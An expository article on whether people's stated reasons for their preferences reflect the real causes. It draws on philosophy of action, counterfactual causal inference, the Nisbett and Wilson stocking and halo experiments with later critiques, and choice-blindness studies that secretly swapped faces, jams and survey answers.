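# Why people prefer what they prefer: self-reported reasons, separable causes and how causal explanations are tested

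## What it means to say why someone has a preference

A preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, or to rate it more highly. People have preferences among products, candidates, partners and jobs, and can usually explain them when asked. Pollsters and market researchers collect many such explanations, but these may not be correct. Psychologists compare what people say with what influences their choices, philosophers examine what it is to act for a reason, and statisticians and economists work out how to establish that one thing caused another.

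Suppose a friend asks Anna why she rented her flat, and she says, "For the light." The friend may have wanted to know which feature she had in mind when she signed. He may have wanted a justification, since the rent is high and he doubts that the light is worth it. Or he may have wanted to know what made the difference, in which case her answer implies that she would have gone elsewhere had the flat been dark. The word "why" covers all three questions, but philosophers separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action; motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour it and acts on; and explanatory reasons, which explain the action whether or not they guided the person.

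The same answer can be right for one of these questions and wrong for another. In the encyclopedia's example, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will help to reduce child obesity, but the government may have acted partly to benefit members who hold shares in a seller of low-sugar drinks. The answers can differ for Anna too. She may have signed with the light in mind, the light may be a poor reason to pay that rent, and she might have signed even if the flat were dark, because it is five minutes from her office.

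### Acting on a reason and merely having one

Around 1960, many philosophers held that reasons do not cause actions. They thought that giving a reason meant redescribing the action so that it made sense, as when someone explains that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Donald Davidson argued against this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He held that a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Anna wants to live somewhere bright and believes that renting this flat will achieve that.

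Davidson's argument depends on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Anna also wants a short walk to work and believes the flat provides one. Both pairs of desire and belief make sense of her choice equally well, yet she may have acted on only one. An account that only makes sense of the action cannot explain which. For Davidson, the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. People can therefore be mistaken about their own reasons. He gives the example of a poisoner who wants to spare Charles pain and would also be glad to be rid of him: "You may be wrong about which motive made you do it."

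Opponents replied that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting light with renting flats. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that this mattered. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He added that what looks in retrospect like *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time.

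Davidson's position became the majority view, though his argument is weaker than its influence suggests. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* reviews two replies that identify the reason someone acted on without appeal to causes. Carl Ginet identifies it by the intention that accompanies the action, while George Wilson and Scott Sehon identify it by the action's purpose. Capraru accepts that these replies meet the original challenge, but he argues that they don't explain why people so regularly do what they have reason to do, which would be a remarkable coincidence if reasons had no causal power. Davidson also later raised a difficulty for his own view, which Speaks (2004) sets out in lecture notes on the essay. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the outcome, but he did not let go for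 that reason. Causation therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for acting on a reason.

### Her reason and the reason why

If a stated reason is a claim about a cause, evidence can show it to be false. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson looked for such evidence. In their best-known experiment, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for features such as its knit or weave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little insight into what produces their choices.

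In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015) thinks that this conclusion confuses the reason why a person made a choice with the person's own reason for making it. He uses the term "agential reason" for a consideration on which a person actually acts. The position of the stockings was nobody's agential reason. It may explain why a shopper saw the right-hand pair as smoother, but she acted on the supposed smoothness. She was wrong about the stockings but reported her own reason correctly. Sandis gives the example of a cow that dies of BSE. The disease is the reason for the cow's death, but it would be absurd to call it the cow's reason for dying. In the same way, the colour of a package can be the reason why a customer chooses a product without being *her* reason for choosing it.

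In another of Sandis's examples, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. The belief is false, and Frank holds it because of a gender bias he is unaware of. His report of what he considered is accurate, but the bias still affected the outcome. A court that wanted to know his intention would need a different answer from a company that wanted to know why it hires so few women.

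Sandis proposes that a reported reason plays no part in a choice only if the hidden influence would have produced that choice whatever the person believed. He thinks everyday reports usually pass this test, and he cites a 1950s marketing trial in which housewives tried detergent from three differently coloured boxes for a few weeks. The contents were identical, but the women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the third. According to Sandis, packaging sells a product by making people believe it is better. This is plausible, but the trial does not establish it, because nobody varied the women's beliefs while keeping the box the same. The women might equally have liked a box first and then found something to say about its contents.

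In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle reaches a more cautious conclusion, which the evidence supports better. He notes that "Why did you choose this?" can be a request for reasons or for causes. He also rejects "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that an action has a single real cause which the person either names or misses. The position of the stockings and their apparent quality may both have contributed to a shopper's choice, or position may have affected it by making one pair look better. The stocking experiment does not distinguish these possibilities from the sceptical one, that the stated reason played no part. But even a shopper who truthfully cites the weave gives no hint that moving the stockings would have changed her choice, which matters to anyone who uses stated reasons as evidence.

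### Causes as differences between outcomes

The claim that something "would have changed her choice" is counterfactual. It describes what would have happened if one factor had been different and everything it does not affect had stayed the same. Statisticians define causes in these terms. A factor is a cause of a preference if the preference would have been different without it or with a different value of it. The statistician Paul Holland stresses that a cause therefore always needs a comparison. His 1986 paper, *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between two potential responses, the one she would give under the treatment and the one she would give under a specified alternative.

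Anna and three other people might each view the same flat at noon, when it is sunny, or in the evening, when it is dim. Each person would give it some rating out of ten after a noon viewing and some rating after an evening viewing. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Person | Rating if bright | Rating if dim | Effect of light | Viewing attended | Rating on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
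| Anna | 8 | 8 | 0 | noon | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | +4 | noon | 9 |
| Clara | 6 | 3 | +3 | evening | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | +1 | evening | 3 |

The light matters a great deal to Ben but makes no difference to Anna, who would have liked the flat just as much if it had been dark. She may still be sincere when she says that she chose it for the light. She may even be right in Davidson's sense, if the light caused her choice and the short walk to work would have led her to the same choice without it.

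A researcher studying these four people has only the last two columns. Each person attended one viewing, so one of their two ratings is always missing, and the effect on that person can't be calculated. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole subject as a missing-data problem for this reason.

Holland describes two ways around this problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The scientific solution is to expose the same thing to both conditions in turn, as when someone flicks a switch to see whether it controls a lamp. This works if the response does not depend on when the test happens and the earlier condition has no lasting effect. A lamp usually meets both requirements, but Anna would remember the first viewing during the second, which is the main obstacle for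 trials on one person. The statistical solution estimates the average effect, the mean change in the outcome when the factor changes across a whole group, instead of the effect on an individual. In the table the average effect is (0 + 4 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2 points. This equals the difference between the mean of the "bright" column, 6.75, and the mean of the "dim" column, 4.75, so a researcher can estimate the average effect by measuring some people in one condition and different people in the other.

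The factor named as a cause has to be definite. Wang and colleagues point out that the definition of an effect assumes that each treatment has only one version and that one person's treatment does not alter another person's outcome. "Light" could mean a noon viewing, larger windows or the absence of a tower block opposite, and each might affect the ratings differently. If Ben and Clara are a couple and discuss the flat, his viewing may also change her rating. Holland goes further and excludes as a cause any attribute that could not have been different for the person. On his account, schooling can be a cause of a student's test score, but the student's race or gender cannot. By that standard, "she is the sort of person who loves light" describes Anna without naming a cause of her choice.

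### Confounding and random assignment

The recorded ratings average 8.5 for the noon viewers and 3 for the evening viewers, a difference of 5.5 points, which is nearly three times the true average effect. Suppose that Anna and Ben are desperate to move, so they rushed to book the first slot of the day and would rate almost any flat generously. Their eagerness is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (the hour of the viewing) and the outcome (the rating) and so makes the two vary together. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme, where motivated and better-educated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Researchers can compare like with like by grouping people by motivation and education, but this removes the bias only if they have measured every confounder that matters.

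Random assignment deals with confounders that nobody has measured. If a coin toss or a lottery decides who views the flat at noon, the viewers' eagerness, income, age and other characteristics cannot influence the hour. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) explains that randomisation balances both observed and unobserved characteristics, so a simple difference between group means estimates the average effect. This balance holds on average over many possible draws, but a single small draw can be far off. There are six ways to send two of the four people at noon and two in the evening, and they give differences of 5.5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1.5 points. Their mean is exactly 2, the true average effect, but a researcher who happened to get −1.5 could conclude that light makes a flat less attractive. With hundreds of viewers, such errors become small.

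Randomisation does not settle Anna's own case. Wang and colleagues separate interventional questions, about what would happen if everyone received a treatment, from counterfactual ones, about what would have happened to a particular person given what did happen. For example, suppose someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on expected winnings, but given how the coin fell, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Counterfactual questions depend on how the same person's two potential outcomes are related, which even a randomised experiment does not reveal.

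### From "why" to "what if"

"What does light do to ratings?" and "Why did Anna choose this flat?" also differ in form. In *Why ask Why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) call the first a forward causal question, which starts from a cause and asks for its effects, and the second a reverse causal question, which starts from an effect and asks for its causes. A forward question can be about the past, as in "Did the noon sun raise Anna's rating last March?", which names a factor and asks what it did.

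Forward questions, which ask about the effects of a cause, have definite answers even when those answers are hard to obtain. For example, a researcher can ask how much a $100 donation would change a challenger's expected share of the vote in a congressional race. Reverse questions ask about the causes of an effect, such as why sitting members of Congress receive so much more money than their challengers. Donors may like to back a winner, recognise the name or want favours, or the sitting members may be better politicians. All of these could be true to different degrees, and they could interact. Gelman and Imbens hold that a reverse question in general has no well-defined answer, even for someone with all possible data. The list of candidate causes has no natural end, and the question doesn't specify how to divide the credit among them.

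Gelman and Imbens nevertheless think reverse questions are useful, because people ask "why" when something conflicts with what they expected. Suppose third-floor flats get higher ratings than first-floor flats with the same plan, from viewers of the same age and income. In Gelman and Imbens's notation, a researcher who assumed the floor was irrelevant would expect the rating *Y* to be independent of the floor *Z* once the known characteristics *W* are fixed, and it is not. The researcher could add a missing cause *X*, such as light, if higher flats get more of it and the potential ratings *Y(x)* at any given level of light are unrelated to the floor. The researcher could instead add a missing attribute *V* of the viewers, such as keenness, if only keen viewers climb the stairs. Either variable could explain the difference, and researchers may reasonably differ over which is more useful. Gelman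 and Imbens make the same point about the finding that taller people earn more. One researcher might trace it to childhood nutrition and another to adult health, and both could be right.

Some readers find this too generous. When Andrew Gelman presented the paper on his blog, one commenter objected that science favours questions with well-defined answers and took the authors' admission as a strong reason to avoid reverse questions. Another replied that the broad question is a research goal, which scientists pursue by turning it into narrower, testable questions. In the same discussion, Gelman gave the example that asking what caused the rise in lung cancer in the twentieth century leads researchers to ask how smoking affects cancer. The paper quotes a commercial case from the statistician Kaiser Fung. When sales fall at a company such as Procter & Gamble, executives want to know why, and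 analysts can list suspects such as a disliked advertisement or late coupons. To measure the effect of each kind of marketing, they can vary the spending across regions of the country.

Anna's "for the light" can be one of those suspects, a hypothesis that a researcher can turn into a forward question and test on many viewers. Stated reasons are less reliable as a full list of suspects. In the stocking experiment, no participant mentioned the position of the pairs unprompted, and when the experimenters asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect. A researcher who considered only the causes that shoppers proposed would have tested knit and weave but not position.

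## How people arrive at explanations of their own choices

The shoppers in the stocking experiment cited the knit or the weave, although the four pairs did not differ in either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed an explanation for such answers that psychologists and philosophers still debate.

Before Nisbett and Wilson, other psychologists had suggested that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. In George Miller's example, a person asked for their mother's maiden name answers at once, but when asked how the name came to mind can only say that it just did. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that nobody had tested this view on judgements and choices. The view also did not explain how people can talk fluently about why they like someone or took a job, and it seems unlikely that these explanations are always wrong.

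### Inferring a cause instead of observing it

On their account, a shopper might, for example, like a pair of stockings more because it lies on the right. She knows where the stockings are and that she likes them, but she does not observe the position affecting her liking. When someone asks why she chose that pair, she has no memory of the influence to consult. Instead, she considers what usually makes people like stockings, decides that the knit is a sensible reason and the position is not, and says she chose them for the knit.

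On this account she has not used introspection, which means learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that other people cannot. A stranger could have made the same guess. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not there. He uses private information only for that check.

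People get these general theories from several places. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping when a traffic light changes. Others are shared cultural assumptions, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. Some come from personal observation, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. When none of these is available, people look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning. Most of these theories need not be false, but even a sound one gives a wrong answer when it does not fit the particular case.

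The account therefore predicts that people's reports will be accurate when the real cause is salient and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be poor when the real cause looks irrelevant (the order in which someone saw the options), when it is an absence (a host who never smiled), or when it seems too small for its effect. Insomniacs, for instance, blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room.

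Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of what they were attending to, what they feel and what they intend, and that this sometimes lets them explain their behaviour better than an observer could. For example, a man who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back can explain his irritation better than a stranger can. But his advantage comes from remembering his past reactions, and he still has to infer that the slap caused this one.

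### The experiments behind the account

Only 52 passers-by took part in the stocking experiment. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites a later paper by Nisbett and Wilson for the split, which was 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from the leftmost pair to the rightmost. That is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, compared with the 13 expected for each pair if position made no difference. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven between one and two times in a hundred. The effect is therefore probably real, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of its size. The experimenters found it by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. Some of the shoppers who denied that position influenced them were presumably right.

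Nisbett and Wilson next tested influences that people could easily put into words. They had 81 male students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

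When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. To test whether the students were really aware of this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had probably influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent across the eight words. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cue had probably influenced, which suggests that they were guessing.

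A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier gives more direct evidence that people can credit the wrong cause. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Asked how, they said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be no help. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint said that the decoy had helped and the real hint had not. This casts doubt even on the reports that named the right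 cause, because people evidently credited whichever hint looked more like the solution.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found that people reversed cause and effect when explaining their own judgements. They showed 118 students one of two seven-minute videos of a Belgian teacher with a marked accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards his students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. The students who saw the warm version liked him much better (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale), and most of them found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same qualities irritating. When asked whether their liking for him had affected these ratings, most students said no. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

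To check that the teacher had not simply smiled more in the warm version, the experimenters played both videos without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. This did not test whether his accent was the same. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the students who saw the cold version might have been partly right, if his looks and accent were unattractive to begin with. In that case, the students who saw the warm version were mistaken in thinking that these qualities had no effect.

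The account also implies that people will name plausible causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies lacked a passage describing the baby's messy crib. The average emotional impact was practically the same with and without the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. In another experiment, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55 per cent said that it had lowered at least one of them. By contrast, most students who saw the film out of focus correctly said that this had made no difference. These results concern averages, so a passage that increased the impact for some readers and reduced it for others could have influenced many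 people without changing the mean.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose the situations they studied largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. The experiments therefore show that such errors happen, but not how often they happen in everyday life. In their defence, they reported that they were as bad at predicting the results as the participants were at reporting what had influenced them. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant had one.

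### Comparing the chooser with an outsider

A correct explanation could come from introspection or from a good guess. Nisbett and Wilson proposed to distinguish the two by asking the same question of an outsider who has only a short description of the situation. If people can observe what influences them, they should explain their judgements better than the outsider does. If the outsider does equally well and makes the same mistakes, there is no need to suppose that the participants know anything about the causes that the outsider doesn't.

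In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. The participants denied that the other witnesses had influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments made the same mistake, predicting that other witnesses would make no difference.

In 1977, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's accounts of what influenced their judgments with observers' predictions and with the actual effects. Female students read a woman's application to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied whether the file described her as attractive, as academically outstanding, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The students rated how much they liked the applicant and how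 sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how each of the five details had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file answered questions such as how a woman's attractiveness would influence how much they liked her. The experimenters measured the actual effect of a detail as the difference in average rating between students who were given it and students who were not.

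The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Students' reports and observers' guesses | Students' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

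The students agreed closely with the observers on every judgement but were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success is supposed to count. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, and that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

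The agreement between the two groups is impressive, but the accuracy figures are less reliable than they look. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so −.31 and .14 are both very uncertain. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also object to using similarity as a test at all, arguing that it confounds tests of the hypothesis. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. Anna, who rented the flat, might remember thinking about the light while a stranger guesses that light matters to tenants, and their answers would match.

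### The reanalysis and the attempts to repeat the test

In the best-known reply, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had made their theory impossible to refute, because an accurate report counted as a lucky guess and an inaccurate one as proof that people lack access to their mental processes. They also objected that nobody had defined these "processes". The comparison with observers partly answers the first objection, because it separately measures which causes people find plausible.

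The statistical objection was more damaging. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged the reports across students before comparing them with the effects. If a spilled cup of coffee makes Ben like an applicant two points more and Clara two points less, and both report this correctly, the average effect and the average report are both zero, and the averages don't show that either person was accurate. Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each student's ratings with her own reports. They described the result as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes. *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's 1983 thesis reviewing the dispute, describes the correlations as small but significant, with students who said that a detail had influenced them tending to give ratings above the average for it.

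That means the near-zero correlations in the table cannot show that individuals are ignorant of their own reasons. It does not quite establish that their reports come from introspection, though. A student's belief that she warms to clumsy people may shape both her rating of the applicant and her report, and Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for that sort of private knowledge.

Critics also objected that each participant had seen only one version of the situation. A student who has watched only the cold teacher cannot compare her reaction with the one she would have had to the warm teacher, and the researchers could detect the effect only by comparing groups. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that ordinary life is no different, because people meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never two who differ only in warmth. Their reply is fair as a point about everyday explanations, but in making it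 they concede that participants had little means of answering the question they were asked.

Studies in which each participant judged many cases had conflicting results. MacCoun describes a 1981 study by Peter Wright and Lance Rip in which 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 invented colleges. People described how they themselves weighted the colleges' features more accurately than their relatives did. In another study, women recorded their mood and its possible causes every day for two months. When they later explained what had affected their mood, their explanations differed greatly from a statistical analysis of the diaries and were almost identical to outsiders' guesses. MacCoun's own participants rated 32 people from lists of traits and were significantly accurate about what had influenced them, but neither thinking aloud nor paying close attention made them significantly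 more accurate.

A French experiment suggests one reason for such differences. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the Nisbett and Bellows study with 96 business students. They told half to form an overall impression of the applicant and half to memorise as many details as possible. The correlation between reported and actual effects was .25 in the first group and .97 in the second. The two groups gave much the same explanations (the correlation between them was .85) and differed mainly in their judgements. Beauvois and Cambon think that the students who memorised the file formed no opinion as they read, so when they had to give one, they worked it out from the same theories that they later used to explain it. If so, their reports were accurate because their judgements followed the theories, rather than because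 remembering the details helped them see what had influenced them.

### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, examined when verbal reports are reliable. In their model, people briefly hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory, where they can put it into words. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and they can recall it later, with gaps and errors. If they never attended to something, they have no memory of it and can answer questions about it only by inference. Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports in earlier research to such questions.

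People can report the steps of a mental process when those steps pass through short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report intermediate results such as 315, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer in one step and has no intermediate results to report. People also become less able to report their steps with practice, because the process becomes automatic and the steps stop passing through short-term memory.

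Reports are most trustworthy when people say what they are thinking as they think it, or immediately afterwards, and when the question is about a particular occasion rather than how they generally do things. The question should also suggest as little as possible, because a person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may be guessing, whereas one who mentions X unprompted probably did use it. Above all, researchers should ask for thoughts rather than explanations, because, according to Ericsson and Simon, people may not have access to the reasons for many of their everyday actions.

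Under good conditions, what people say and what they do can match closely. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people announced where they would put a card before sorting it, and put it elsewhere on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But good conditions do not guarantee that verbal reports are valid. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, sometimes in silence and sometimes while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud made them better at choosing between gambles, although Ericsson and Simon's model predicted no change on that task. When students described their thoughts after finishing a problem, they forgot or invented a substantial amount on all four tasks, at least when judged against what they said while thinking aloud.

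The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon would not have expected the shoppers to report the effect of position. If Anna had talked aloud as she walked round the flat, they would have trusted her remarks about the light as a record of what she noticed, but those remarks would not show whether she would have turned down the same flat if it had been dark.

### Introspection and knowledge of causes

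*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment against introspection make two mistakes. The first, which it calls the fallacy of equivocal targets, is to treat the psychological causes of a decision process as the object of introspection, when the proper object is the process itself. The second, the fallacy of equivocal mechanisms, is to confuse introspection with reasoning about the decision and with looking back on it.

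The objection is a good one against anyone who concludes from the stocking study that people cannot observe their own deliberation. A shopper might notice every thought she has while comparing the pairs and still not learn that their position affected her. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. They wrote that showing this would require researchers to interrupt people in the middle of a decision, tell them to attend to their thinking or train them to observe it, and the experiments did none of these.

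For the same reason, the objection does much less to rescue stated reasons as evidence about causes.

### Later evidence on position and priming

Some later studies confirm that position can affect choices between identical things, but they disagree about the direction. In 1995 Nicholas Christenfeld reported that shoppers in southern California preferred the middle. When a supermarket displayed the same product in three rows, 52 per cent of the items taken came from the middle row, and with four rows 71 per cent came from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the study in Japan and found a preference for the right, though a much weaker one than in the experiment with stockings. With four rows, 181 of 616 items (29 per cent) came from the rightmost row, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. In a university cafeteria, diners took on average about 129 pairs of chopsticks from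 the right-hand bin, 86 from the middle and 66 from the left. Other studies in real and simulated shops have found no effect of left-to-right position.

The direction of the effect may depend on which hand people use. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and other colleagues, participants picked products from shelves in a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm. The cuff was supposedly for monitoring, but its real purpose was to make them use a particular hand. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost. Hand use may explain the chopsticks result, but it does not obviously explain the stockings result, since those shoppers were judging quality and giving a verdict. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested another cause, the habit of looking at several items before settling on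 one. The field studies cannot show whether people would have denied the influence, because nobody asked the diners or shoppers for their reasons.

Research on priming, in which exposure to a word or image affects a later response, once seemed to provide much wider support for unnoticed influences. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found no such slowing in 2012 when they timed the walkers with infrared sensors, and many other striking effects of this type have failed to replicate. Those failures do not count directly against the word-pair experiment, because there is much better evidence that a recently learned word makes related words come to mind more easily than that it changes how people walk.

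Wilson later made a more modest claim. In 1977 he and Nisbett had suggested that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, whereas *Self-Knowledge*, his 2004 review with Elizabeth Dunn, discusses why people lack "full access" to them. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no experimental research programme was continuing its work. One obstacle is that a researcher must know what caused a particular person's choice before calling that person's explanation wrong, and the stocking experiment identifies the cause only for the group as a whole.

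## Reasons given for choices that were never made

A researcher can show that a person's explanation for a choice is wrong without knowing what caused the choice, as long as the explanation cites something that cannot have caused it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) created such cases in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by asking people to choose between two photographs, secretly handing them the one they had rejected, and asking why they had chosen it.

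### A choice, a swap and a question

The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces. On each trial the experimenter held up two cards, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. Some participants had two seconds to decide, some had five, and the rest took as long as they liked. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table for the participant to pick up. On six trials he immediately asked the participant to explain the choice.

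On three of those six, the participant picked up the wrong face. The experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. He passed this card over while his sleeve covered the original, so the picture was out of sight for only about two seconds.

The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants objected to 46 of them, or 13 per cent. They objected more often when they had unlimited time, but even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces caught no more than 27 per cent. Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions and described such an experiment as a hypothetical case. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the swaps. He then revealed the trick and let participants pick out any photographs they now suspected. Counting all late detections,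 participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the swaps.

Johansson and his colleagues named this effect choice blindness, and it also occurs with products. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a supermarket stall where customers compared two jams or two teas and then sampled their favourite again. A concealed chamber in the jars let the researchers switch the contents. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

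### How the reasons compared

Independent raters compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces, without knowing which were which, and found almost no difference. After a swap, people were no more likely to have nothing to say. Their answers were about as long (38 characters on average, against 33) and sounded equally certain, specific and emotionally engaged. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5 per cent of those answers.

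Some of the answers could not have been true. A participant might say she liked the woman's earrings when the woman she had actually chosen wore none. Other answers clearly came from the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Others, such as "she has a nice face", fit either photograph.

If a participant explains her choice by citing the earrings of a woman she rejected, the earrings cannot have caused that choice. The swaps therefore give evidence about an individual's explanation, which the stocking experiment could not provide. Explanations given after swaps also sounded like those given after ordinary choices, so fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that a stated reason is correct.

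Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that people normally make up their reasons. Their comparison does not establish this, because the raters judged how the answers sounded, and a remembered reason can sound just like an invented one. Someone who chose a woman for her smile may remember this and say so, while someone holding the wrong photograph may look at it and mention the earrings, and both answers will be short and confident.

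When a participant was handed the photograph she had chosen, the researchers could not tell how she arrived at her reasons. A remark about the face's smile might come from memory or from a fresh look, and might be correct in either case. When the photographs were swapped, a participant who described the wrong face could be right about her choice only by luck. The experiment therefore shows that people can give fluent reasons that played no part in a choice, but not how often they do so in everyday life.

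### What an accepted swap does to later choices

In a further experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. People repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56 per cent of the time when there had been one. When they later rated the photographs one at a time, they also tended to give higher ratings to the faces they had wrongly taken to be their choices.

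The same chapter describes an experiment on political attitudes, carried out on the streets of Malmö and Lund a few weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election. People stated how they intended to vote, then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. While they did so, the experimenter secretly filled in a second strip of answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the originals. He asked people to justify some of the altered answers, added up the score with them and asked again how they intended to vote.

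People noticed only 20 per cent of the altered answers, and those who did almost always assumed that they had misread the question. Ten per cent switched their support from one coalition to the other, and 22 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The researchers concluded that more than half of the participants were open to changing sides. That figure overstates the swap's effect, because it includes people who were undecided throughout and others who only became less sure. The experiment also measured voting intentions only a few minutes after the swap and did not record how people voted.

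*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had accepted a false account of their own opinions still leaned towards it a week later. The change was larger when people had given reasons for the false opinion than when they had only acknowledged it.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of self-ignorance this reveals. One interpretation is that the person is wrong about her own choice and credits herself with a preference she does not have. Another is that believing she chose the second face makes her prefer it, so she reports her current preference correctly and is unaware only that it has changed and why. The second choices favour this interpretation, at least for the people who went on to choose the swapped face. Even so, their explanations were often wrong, because "I chose her because..."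 is a claim about the earlier choice, and a preference that began after that choice cannot have caused it.

### Not noticing, not saying and not caring

A person who raises no objection may not have noticed the swap, may have noticed it and kept quiet, which researchers call covert detection, or may have had such a weak preference that she did not care which picture she got. Her answer is confabulation only if it is sincere, so someone who knows she has the wrong photograph and makes up a reason for it is playing along rather than confabulating.

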